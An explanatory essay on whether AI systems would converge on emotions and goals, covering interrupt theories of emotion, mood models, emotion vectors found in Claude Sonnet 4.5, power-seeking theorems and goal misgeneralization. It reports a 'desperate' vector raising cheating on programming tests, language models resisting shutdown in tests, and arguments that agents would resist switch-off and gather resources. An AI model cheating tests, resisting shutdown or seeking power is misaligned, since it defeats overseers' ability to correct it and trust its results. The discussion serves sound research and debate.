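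Handling goals in a queue doesn't work when something urgent happens, such as a branch breaking overhead. Simon listed three kinds of interruption: sudden events, urgent bodily needs, and thoughts or memories that make a person anxious. He held that a racing heart is a result of the interruption, not its cause. As evidence, he cited animals that still behaved emotionally after researchers destroyed many of the connections between the brain and the nerves that control bodily arousal.

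The theory also predicts when people will be emotional. A beginner on a bicycle keeps interrupting a conversation to watch the road. With practice he can ride and talk at the same time, so he needs fewer interruptions and shows less emotion. Other people are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings, which may be why dealing with them is so emotional. Simon accepted that his theory probably didn't cover some of what we call emotion, such as being deeply moved by music.

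*Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) makes a similar argument about machines. It describes emotions as arising when something that affects one motive disturbs the processes that other motives started, as when bad news about a friend ruins an afternoon's work. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) argues again that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs alarms that can override its slower thinking. The alarms have to be fast, so they will be fairly crude, and a robot that has them can get into emotional states.

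He claimed that intelligence requires mechanisms that make emotions possible as a side effect, and he complains that many readers took the 1981 paper to mean that intelligence requires emotions themselves. Similarly, a house needs a smoke alarm but not false alarms, though any alarm sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes go off because of burnt toast.

### Five modes

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) proposes that emotions are more than side effects. In this theory, the mind consists of many specialized processors, each with its own goal. Some messages between processors have detailed content, such as where a noise came from. Others are simple signals that lack such details and spread through the whole system, as a hormone spreads through the body. These signals switch some processors on and others off, which puts the mind into one of a few *modes*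 and keeps it there.

For example, someone watching television alone hears a door open. Fear pulls his attention from the screen, prepares him to run, and keeps him alert after the noise has stopped. The signal works quickly because no part of his mind has to reason about the best response first. His expression may also alarm anyone who comes in. Oatley and Johnson-Laird think emotions evolved further in social species to coordinate plans between individuals.

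They propose at least five basic modes, which occur at typical turning points in a plan:

| Emotion | What has happened | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Parts of the plan are succeeding | Continue, with adjustments |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed, or a goal is lost | Do nothing, or look for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the agent's safety | Stop, watch closely or escape |
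| Anger | Something blocks the plan | Try harder, or attack |
| Disgust | Something tastes or smells wrong | Reject it, or withdraw |

The first four turning points could arise for almost any agent that makes plans. A delivery robot can lose a goal or meet an obstacle, but it never eats, so it has no use for disgust at food. Oatley and Johnson-Laird chose these five partly because people in different cultures recognize the matching facial expressions. The list therefore depends on observations of humans as well as on the general problem of managing several goals.

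### Mood and the fruit trees

A mood lasts longer than a fright and affects how we judge things unrelated to its cause. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) argues that this seemingly irrational effect helps an animal learn. Suppose rain makes fruit more plentiful on every tree in a forest. An animal that learns about each tree separately will be surprised by every one. If several good surprises put it in a good mood, and that mood makes the next fruit seem even better, it will raise its expectations faster.

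*Navigating Uncertainty* gives a version of this model that it attributes to Eldar and Niv. The agent has an estimate *Q* of what an option will yield and a mood *μ* between −1 and 1. After it receives a reward *r*,

perceived reward = *r* × *γ*^*μ*

*Q* becomes *Q* + *α*(perceived reward − *Q*)

*μ* becomes tanh[ *μ* + *η*(*r* − *Q* − *μ*) ]

The last line uses the value of *Q* from before the reward. *α* and *η* are learning rates, *γ* sets how strongly mood affects the perceived reward, and the tanh function keeps the mood between −1 and 1.

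Suppose an animal in a neutral mood expects 0.5 kilograms of fruit from each tree, but every tree now has 1 kilogram. If *α* is 0.2, *η* is 0.5 and *γ* is 2, its first three visits go like this:

| Tree | Mood on arrival | Perceived fruit (kg) | New expectation for that tree (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1.28 | 0.66 |

Without a mood, the new expectation would be 0.60 for all three trees.

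Experiments on people support both halves of the model. In a gambling game that 18,420 people played on their phones, happiness depended on whether results were better than expected, not on total winnings. In another experiment, people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set that paid out about as often. Among people with less stable emotions, the winners later preferred the second set and the losers preferred the first. They had learned to place a higher value on the machines they played in a better mood.

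*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* models happiness as a weighted sum of recent results, with the latest counting most. On average, the model accounted for 64% to 69% of the variation in people's happiness ratings in three experiments, and 47% in a clinical one. But happiness may not track reward as such. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness followed surprises about probability, which helped people learn the task, and not surprises that were irrelevant to learning. This would change the formula for mood, but it fits the idea that mood exists to help learning.

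The same feedback can go wrong when a bad mood makes results seem worse, which causes more disappointment and a worse mood. Eldar and colleagues suggest that such loops contribute to depression and bipolar disorder. A machine that used this rule could develop them too.

Whether a machine would benefit from the rule depends on what else it can do. Mood is a shortcut for an animal that doesn't know why the fruit has increased. A harvesting robot with rainfall records could infer the cause and revise its expectations for every tree at once. *How mood tunes prediction* extends the model from rewards to prediction errors in general, so in principle a learner without rewards might also benefit from something like mood.

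### Why satisfaction fades

People soon get used to a higher salary, and they compare it with what they think they should have. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the optimal reward framework to ask whether these habits could be useful. They gave simulated learners an internal reward with three parts:

*w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − *ρ*)

The first part is the reward *r* that the task provides. The second compares this reward with what the learner expected, *Q*, so a reward becomes less satisfying as the learner gets used to it. The third compares the reward with an aspiration level, *ρ*. The researchers searched for the aspiration level and the weights on the three parts that led learners to collect the most task reward over their lifetimes.

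Learners that used expectations and comparisons learned faster and collected more task reward than standard learners in a wide range of environments, particularly when rewards were rare or changed over time. They were also less happy, if we count internal reward as happiness, as the researchers did.

Dissatisfaction can help a robot find its charger. Suppose all the robot's estimates start at 0. If it turns left, finds nothing and receives a reward of 0, its estimate for turning left stays at 0, the same as for directions it hasn't tried. But if *ρ* is 0.1 and *w*₃ is 1, finding nothing gives an internal reward of −0.1. The estimate for turning left falls below the others, so the robot will try another direction next time.

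Learners do worse if their aspiration level is too high, and they stay dissatisfied without improving when many options are nearly the same. The benefit of dissatisfaction also depends on the learner's limits. Dubey and colleagues deliberately studied simple learners that had no map of their surroundings and explored by occasionally making random moves. A robot that recorded where it had looked could search well without being dissatisfied, just as the simulated bird needed no reward for novelty once it could remember its search.

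### A need for signals is not a need for fear

One objection to these theories is that they leave out the body. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that emotions are part of how the brain regulates the body, and that feelings depend on the brain's representation of bodily changes. If he is right, a system with no body to keep alive could have interrupt signals without having emotions. Simon cited animals whose brains had lost much of their control over bodily arousal, but this evidence only partly answers the objection, because the animals still had bodies to protect.

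In *Emotions*, Sloman (1990) accepts part of the objection. He thinks the full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled, would require a human-like body or a simulation of one, and that feeling an emotion requires extra self-monitoring mechanisms. But he thinks an intelligence with almost no body could be excited about a coming mathematical discovery and disappointed when it fails.

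Sloman also rejects Damasio's best-known argument that intelligence requires emotion. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotion and intelligence, but this doesn't show that one requires the other, because both may depend on the same mechanism.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has a different objection. She argues that the brain constructs emotions such as fear and anger by applying concepts learned from other people to bodily sensations and the situation, and that evolution did not install a separate mechanism for each. If so, there is no fixed signal for fear that another system could converge on. A language model might still learn the concepts from human text, but it would lack the bodily sensations.

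Sloman also doubts the category itself, because he thinks our everyday idea of emotion mixes up motives, moods and attitudes so badly that scientists can't build clear theories on it. Some emotions also don't look like interruptions. Grief, for example, can last for years and show itself only when something revives it or nothing else demands attention.

The most serious problem for the shared-constraint argument is that very different signals could do the same job. When someone presses a key, a computer's processor pauses its current program, handles the key press and then resumes. This meets Simon's requirements for an interrupt system, but nobody would call it an emotion. A machine with several processors might not need to stop what it is doing, since one processor could monitor for danger while the others kept working. Even when an interruption is necessary, engineers could design the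 system to send a detailed message instead of a crude signal that affects everything. So the functional argument gives us reason to expect an AI system that manages several urgent goals to have some way of changing priorities, but little reason to expect fear, anger and sadness in particular.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

In their April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for representations of emotions and tested whether these affected the model's behavior. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They recorded the model's activations on the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The result for each word is an *emotion vector*, a list of numbers that describes how the model's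 activations differ when a text involves that emotion.

These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the rest of the message was the same.

The researchers then measured the model's preferences among 64 activities. They asked it to choose one activity from every possible pair, presented in both orders, and turned the 4,032 choices into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher when their descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and lower when they activated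 the "hostile" vector more strongly (−0.74).

To test for cause and effect, they *steered* the model by adding a vector to its activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would have a 77% chance after the first change and a 15% chance after the second. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those associated with higher scores in the first experiment also tended to raise scores when added (a correlation of 0.85).

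Steering also affected misaligned behavior, which is behavior the developers didn't intend. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "desperate" vector made such behavior more common, including cheating on programming tests that the model couldn't pass honestly, while adding the "calm" vector made it less common. In some cases of cheating under the "desperate" vector, the model's written reasoning was composed and methodical, with no visible sign of desperation.

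### A fright that leaves no trace

After a fright, a person may stay jumpy while thinking about something else. The researchers found no such lasting state in Claude's activity. The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the text Claude is processing or about to write. While Claude writes about a grieving widow, the vectors reflect her grief, and when the story ends they may return to the emotion that fits the assistant's reply.

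Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had in dialogues where the character expressed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, while the classifier was right in 39% to 83% of new cases, depending on the type of dialogue. But when they tried it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

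There could still be a lasting state that these methods miss. The model can also use attention to recover how a character felt from earlier text. This may be enough to make an assistant sound worried for a whole conversation, but it differs from a mode that keeps a system on alert. If someone deleted the alarming message and every later reference to it, a standard language model would have nothing left to make it sound worried, whereas a person who forgot what had frightened them might still be tense.

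### Function without convergence

The steering experiments show that these representations affect what Claude does, so they qualify as functional emotions, but the experiments don't show why training produced them. Sofroniew and colleagues think the representations come from pretraining on human text. Later training changed how active they were. For example, it made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. These changes may reflect the character Anthropic wanted the assistant to have, an explanation that doesn't require the model to have faced an animal's problem of managing urgent needs.

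Imitation could also explain these results. If a model has learned that desperate people cut corners, then strengthening its representation of desperation should make the assistant cut corners too. In one long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noted that it was using up its token budget. This may be convergence, since a limited budget is a real constraint, but the model could also have learned the response from human text, such as descriptions of people rushing to meet a deadline.

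The emotion vectors are also arranged similarly to human emotions. They differ most in how pleasant the emotion is, and they also differ in how intense it is. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, these two differences correlated with the ratings at 0.81 and 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even a simple analysis of the emotion words might give a similar arrangement. They also started from a list of human emotion words, so their method could not reveal a control signal that has no human name.

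Evidence of convergence would have to come from an agent that had never learned from human text. It might be a simulated animal that has to find food, keep warm and avoid predators, and can look at only a small part of its surroundings at a time. Its reward should depend on survival, with no bonus for caution or alertness. Researchers would then look for an internal signal that responds to different dangers, such as a predator or thin ice. The signal should stop the animal from feeding, redirect its attention, and continue for a while after the danger is out of sight.

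Researchers who find such a signal would still need to test what it does. Switching it off should make the animal worse at surviving in a dangerous world, but not in a safe one. They should also remove the constraints one at a time and train the animal again each time. If the functional argument is right, the signal should be weaker or absent in animals that have only one need, can see everything at once, or live in a fully predictable world.

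Even then, the result would support convergence on fear only if animals with quite different designs developed similar signals. Some might instead develop one general alarm, and others a separate alarm for each danger. If most developed something like the five modes that Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe, we would have much better reason to expect those modes in other agents that face the same problems.

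## Instrumental strategies that many goals share

A simulated animal may need something like fear to escape a predator in time. An agent that can plan might avoid danger without such a signal, because it can work out that it will achieve nothing once it no longer exists. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so agents with quite different goals might protect themselves in similar ways. Philosophers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different terminal values have reason to adopt some of the same instrumental strategies.

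### The same means for different ends

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot has reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess, and to protect its goal, because with a different one its future self would play less. It also has reason to acquire more energy and computing power, which would help it play.

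*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have reason to do something without feeling an urge to do it. For example, most people have reason to file a tax return, whatever they want from life.

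The shared constraint in this convergence argument is the structure of the world. Machines with different goals can have reason to keep themselves in existence, because otherwise they can't act, and to acquire energy, because it has many uses. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to refuel sometimes. The drivers don't have to resemble one another. The argument therefore doesn't require shared terminal values, and it can't show that any exist. It also doesn't depend on machines imitating humans. Bostrom separately discusses a machine copied from a human brain, which might inherit that person's motives.

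These reasons have limits, some of which Bostrom points out himself. An agent has reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, as long as some agent with its goal survives. More intelligence isn't always useful enough to justify the resources it requires. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

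Omohundro also expects agents to converge on consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles. But an agent has little reason to remove an inconsistency that nobody will exploit. Bostrom points out that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little if the probabilities it assigns to its beliefs are slightly inconsistent, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

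### One end state or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to end state A. The right door leads to a room with three more doors, which lead to end states B, C and D. The agent knows all this, stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and cares only about its long-run average reward.

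We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw the reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Each of the four states is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The right door is best if the highest reward is at B, C or D, which has probability 3/4. If A is shutdown and the right door leads to 99 other end states, the probability rises to 99/100.

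The theorem doesn't require random rewards. We can take any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 3 and 1, and assign them to the four states in every possible order. In 18 of the 24 orders, the 9 goes to B, C or D. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting rearrangements of this kind.

They also define an agent's power in a state *s* as its ability to achieve a range of goals:

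POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total reward from *s* onwards under the best possible behavior, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer change. E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's power in A is 1/2, the average of a single draw. In the room with three doors it is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

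An action that leads to more power is not always the best one. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first has only a 1/3 probability of being best because it is a detour for most goals. Similarly, a traveller can reach more places from a central station, but the bus from the corner may be a better way to get to a particular destination.

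The result about shutdown is more general. In the game Pac-Man, a player who dies reaches one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. So for most ways of awarding points, an optimal player would avoid immediate death, even though most of these scoring rules are nothing like the game's actual rule.

These results apply when the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and the agent behaves optimally. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one, as B, C and D contain a copy of A.

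The assumptions about rewards matter just as much. If B, C and D always have the same reward, the right door is best only half the time. Designers also don't choose rewards at random. They might reward a robot for switching off when asked, which could make A the best state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

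### Useful to have, costly to get

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help many people get what they want, but few try to make that much because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, a robot whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent is likely to seek it.

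Gallow then asks what we could predict about a perfectly rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He represents those desires by assigning a number to each complete way the world could go, according to how much the agent would like it. He assumes that we expect the same number on average for every world, that each number is as likely to be above that average as below it, and that knowing one number doesn't help us predict the others. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either action in a one-off choice between two. If chance rather than the agent picked between B, C and D, the right door would be better only half the time.

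But some biases do appear when the agent has more actions to choose from or makes several choices in a row. If the values of the possible worlds follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose actions with predictable results. An action that could lead to many different worlds has a value close to the average, so it is less likely to be the best of several options.

In many cases, the agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it will soon choose between an apple and a pear, but could first change its desires so that it is certain to choose the apple. Keeping its desires can lead to either fruit, while changing them can lead only to the apple. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, keeping its desires is best with a probability of 2/3.

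Finally, the agent tends to prefer actions that leave it more choices later. This agrees with the example of the two doors, so Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues less about the mathematics than about what follows from it. He denies that having more choices is the same as surviving or gaining power. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many involve playing at least one round first. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will therefore probably play.

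Gallow adds that an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the thesis is partly true of keeping one's desires but mostly false of the other items on Bostrom's list.

One reply is that random desires are unlike the goals we expect agents to have. In Gallow's model, we can't infer from how much the agent likes one world how much it would like the same world with one more fallen leaf. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* instead considers goals that someone could describe briefly, such as making paperclips or keeping a button pressed. An agent that only wants paperclips doesn't mind how it gets them, so energy and survival are likely to help. This makes the thesis more plausible, but it assumes that the agent's goals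 are of this kind instead of treating them as unknown. We would have to check that assumption against the goals that training produces.

Another dispute is about the cost of acquiring resources. Bostrom expects advanced technology to make resources so easy to acquire that even a small benefit would justify getting more. For example, an agent that only had to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say that its costs will be low without assuming something about its desires. An agent that hates to interrupt its calculations would count having to stop and collect free electricity as a high cost.

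### Optimal agents and trained ones

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, and training a network with a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward. The trained network may pursue the reward, pursue something else that led to reward in training, or have a set of habits with no overall goal.

In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner limited the prediction to learned behavior that optimizes the reward used in training. In 2023 he went further, writing that the theorem, though correct in its narrow technical claims, was practically irrelevant to making AI systems safe because it treated rewards as goals and trained systems as optimal.

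In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli had already tried to remove the assumption of optimal behavior. They replaced it with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing some setting of a decision-maker, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose an agent reaches its favorite of the four end states 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If its favorite is B, C or D, it goes through the right door 90% of the time, and if its favorite is A, 30% of the time. Averaged over the four possible favorites, it goes right 75% of the time, as often as an optimal agent.

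A network that goes left out of habit, regardless of its goal, is not retargetable in this way. Even for a retargetable system, the theorem describes most possible settings, while developers use only a few carefully chosen ones. Turner now thinks this paper contains the same mistake about rewards, in a weaker form.

The thesis should fit capable planners better than weak ones. Arbital gives the example that two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to different moves. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly argues that the strength of the thesis depends on which goals advanced systems are likely to have and how rational they are.

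In tests, some language models have acted to avoid shutdown. Instrumental convergence could explain this, but so could imitation, since human writing contains many stories about computers that resist being switched off. The behavior could also come from instructions. If a user tells a model to finish a task whatever happens, the model may treat shutdown as an obstacle to what the user wants, without having any lasting goal of its own.

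It would help to know whether a model stops resisting shutdown when staying on is no longer useful. If shutting down would complete the task, a model with purely instrumental reasons should let it happen. A model that is imitating a frightened robot, or one that values its survival for its own sake, might still resist.

### When a means becomes an end

People often want things for their own sake that the chess robot would pursue only as a means. Bostrom notes that survival is usually one of our final goals. People also want money, status and knowledge partly for their own sake. A miser keeps saving for the sake of having money, but a father who saves only for his daughter's education has no more reason to save once she has graduated. Similarly, the chess robot should give up any computers it can't use for chess if keeping them uses up resources.

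Evolution can turn a means into an end only when the means stays useful across many environments and the animal is too limited a learner to discover quickly why it is useful. Singh and colleagues' simulated animal, for example, did best when thirst itself was unpleasant. Humans may have come to value status in a similar way, since someone who enjoyed respect would gain allies without having to work out why allies were useful.

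An agent can also come to value a means during its lifetime. Suppose an animal learns to exchange coins for fruit and comes to value a coin at 1. If the fruit seller then leaves and each failed purchase lowers the coin's value by a fifth, the animal still values a coin at about 0.11 after ten failures. An agent that calculated a coin's value from its desire for fruit would value coins at 0 as soon as it learned that the seller had left. But if the animal only collects coins and never tries to spend them, nothing corrects its estimate, and it will keep collecting them as if it wanted them for their own sake.

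For an instrumental strategy to become a terminal value, it has to bring reward often enough that the learner comes to value the strategy itself, and the learner has to keep valuing it after it stops bringing reward. A language model could easily meet the second condition, because its weights normally stay fixed after training. If gathering more information had raised its reward on thousands of tasks, it might keep gathering information even when it already had the answer. That could just be a habit. It would look more like a terminal value if the model understood that the information was useless and gave up something else to get it.

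Some agents might adopt a new final goal on purpose. Bostrom describes an agent that nobody will trade with because it might break its promises. If it can make keeping promises a final goal, and let others verify this, it can make deals it would otherwise miss. Omohundro mentions a harsher case, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers. Both agents must be able to change their own goals and show others the change. People do something similar with less control, as when a couple who don't particularly like children decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

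Outside such cases, an agent that protects its goals has reason to keep its strategies from becoming new goals. The chess robot would play less chess if it came to value computers for their own sake. But it can prevent this only if it can foresee the change and influence its own learning. A network early in training probably can't do either, so its strategies may become terminal values before it is capable enough to prevent it.

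## The origin of terminal values

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used it to test what an agent learns to pursue when two goals earn the same reward. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning on many varied levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Once the agents played well, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

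This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. A score can make this look like partial success. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, mostly by running into coins that happened to be in its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

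The agents did converge on running right, whatever their random starting point, so something about their design or training made "go right" easier to learn than "get the coin". But even two learners inside the same agent could end up with different goals. The *actor* chose the moves, and the *critic* estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the final wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

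More varied training made agents much more likely to go for the coin, even when it was placed at random in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level. Each variation rules out some of the goals that would have earned the same reward, but designers have to think of the variation first. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, but their training didn't settle whether the colour or the shape mattered. When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they went to the gem 89% of the time.

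"Go right" may be just a habit rather than a terminal value. Another game gives a better example of a means that turned into an end. Agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

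### What evolution could and could not specify

People also pursue things that went together with success in the process that shaped them. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, but most people care more about food, love and friendship than about having as many children as possible.

Turner and some other alignment researchers explain this by what genes can and cannot specify. Genes can build a tongue that detects sugar and a brain that treats sweetness as a reward. They can't easily make a girl love her grandmother in particular, because she has to learn who her grandmother is, and each child's brain stores that knowledge in a different pattern of connections. Genes can instead supply a simple rule that usually leads to the right result. A newly hatched gosling, for example, follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother.

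The same argument explains why people don't value genetic fitness itself. No early human had the concept, so none could have valued it more than others did. Selection can only act on differences between individuals, so it could not have favored people who valued fitness.

According to *shard theory*, which Turner helped to develop, when a child gets a reward, her brain strengthens whatever thoughts and actions seem to have led to it. A toddler who enjoys a lollipop becomes more likely to reach for one the next time she sees one. Over the years she acquires many such influences on her decisions, called *shards*, and each becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. One might make her stop to pet a dog, and another might make her finish her homework. On this theory, her values are these shards, not a desire for reward itself. That would explain why most people would refuse to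 press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a family member.

If shard theory is right, two learners will have the same values only if they received similar rewards in similar situations and had similar concepts at the time. Sharing a task does not guarantee any of these.

### Is training more like childhood or like evolution?

Some alignment researchers expect AI systems to end up with goals unlike those their developers reward, and cite human evolution as a precedent. Others reply that AI training is much more like a person's childhood than like evolution. Gradient descent changes the network that does the thinking, as learning changes a child's brain, whereas evolution changes only the genome, which builds a brain that then has to learn. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in the 20 years that selection takes to make one step, and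 nearly all of that learning is lost when the person dies.

They also reject the comparison between modern humans and the CoinRun agents. Langosco's team trained an agent in one setting and tested the same agent in another, but a person who grows up in a city learns there from the start. A Stone Age hunter and a modern city dweller are therefore more like the products of separate training runs. The human species evolved only once, but there are billions of childhoods to study, in which people's values usually have a lot to do with what they found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them.

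This is a good reason to give evolution less weight as a precedent, but it doesn't make goal misgeneralization unlikely. Gradient descent adjusted the CoinRun agents' networks directly, with no evolutionary process behind them, and they still learned the wrong goal. The comparison with childhood also leaves out the source of a child's rewards. Natural selection gave children a liking for warmth, touch and company before any parent began to teach them. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, and later for answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. If values grow out of rewards, we should expect a model's values to reflect what its training rewarded, and those values need not match ours.

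### Would other minds arrive at our morality?

Morality looks like a promising case for convergence, because any group whose members depend on one another faces some of the same problems. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable.

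This is strong evidence that cooperation matters to human morality everywhere, but weaker evidence about minds in general, because all 60 societies consist of one species. Like the anole lizards, they started with the same developmental machinery. The study also looked at seven behaviors chosen in advance because they are cooperative, so it can't show how much of morality concerns something else, such as what people may eat.

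A different kind of social animal might have a different morality. Most honeybee workers never reproduce and instead raise the queen's young. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Bees cooperate at least as well as we do, so the need to cooperate doesn't by itself produce our view that killing a brother is wrong.

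*Nature < Nurture for AIs* defends a bolder view with a thought experiment about octopuses that have invented the transformer. They would have needed chip factories, global supply lines and a way to agree on prices, all of which require cooperation on an enormous scale. The essay argues that octopuses capable of such cooperation would probably have reasonably human values. It also argues that values are built out of concepts, so pressures that lead different minds to the same concepts should also lead them to the same values.

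The second argument skips a step, because agents can share a concept without sharing a goal. Two chess players need the same concept of checkmate, but each wants to checkmate the other. The essay acknowledges that its first argument has not shown that large-scale cooperation amounts to human values, since a civilization devoted to paperclips might be very well coordinated. Suppose another civilization were devoted to staples. Both would do better with rules against theft, so instrumental convergence might give them similar laws, but they would still disagree about what the laws were for. An argument for shared terminal values would also need to explain why both civilizations would start to care about fairness for its own sake.

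Humans may have had a reason to develop terminal values. Someone who feels bad about cheating doesn't have to work out each time whether she will get caught, and others can trust her more. An AI system that could quickly and accurately calculate the consequences of cheating each time would have less need for that feeling.

### Knowing what is good and wanting it

Two minds can share a concept of goodness even if only one of them cares about being good. A con artist, for example, may understand honesty better than his victims do, because his work depends on knowing what they expect of an honest person.

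Caring about what is good can also mean two things, which philosophers call *de re* and *de dicto* motivation. A father who feeds his children because he loves them is motivated *de re*, since he wants to do something that is in fact good, without necessarily asking what goodness requires. A woman who gives to one charity because she thinks it does the most good, and would switch if she learned that another did more, is motivated *de dicto*, since she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Agents like the father will agree only if they happen to love the same things, but agents like the woman could start with different opinions and come to agree by discovering what is best, if their reasoning leads them to the same answer.

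*Convergence and Compromise* asks whether people will converge on this second kind of motivation after very advanced AI arrives. It rejects two reasons for optimism, existing moral agreement and the moral progress people have made so far. One reason for doubt is that people who agree that theft is wrong may never have had to decide what they owe to a digital copy of themselves, so their shared rules have not been tested on such cases.

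One thesis in *Dialogue*, an online debate, is that leading language models grasped what it means to be good, instead of merely mirroring human values, at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* describes a similar hope held by davidad, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA. He thinks some systems are already good enough that further reflection will more likely than not keep them aligned.

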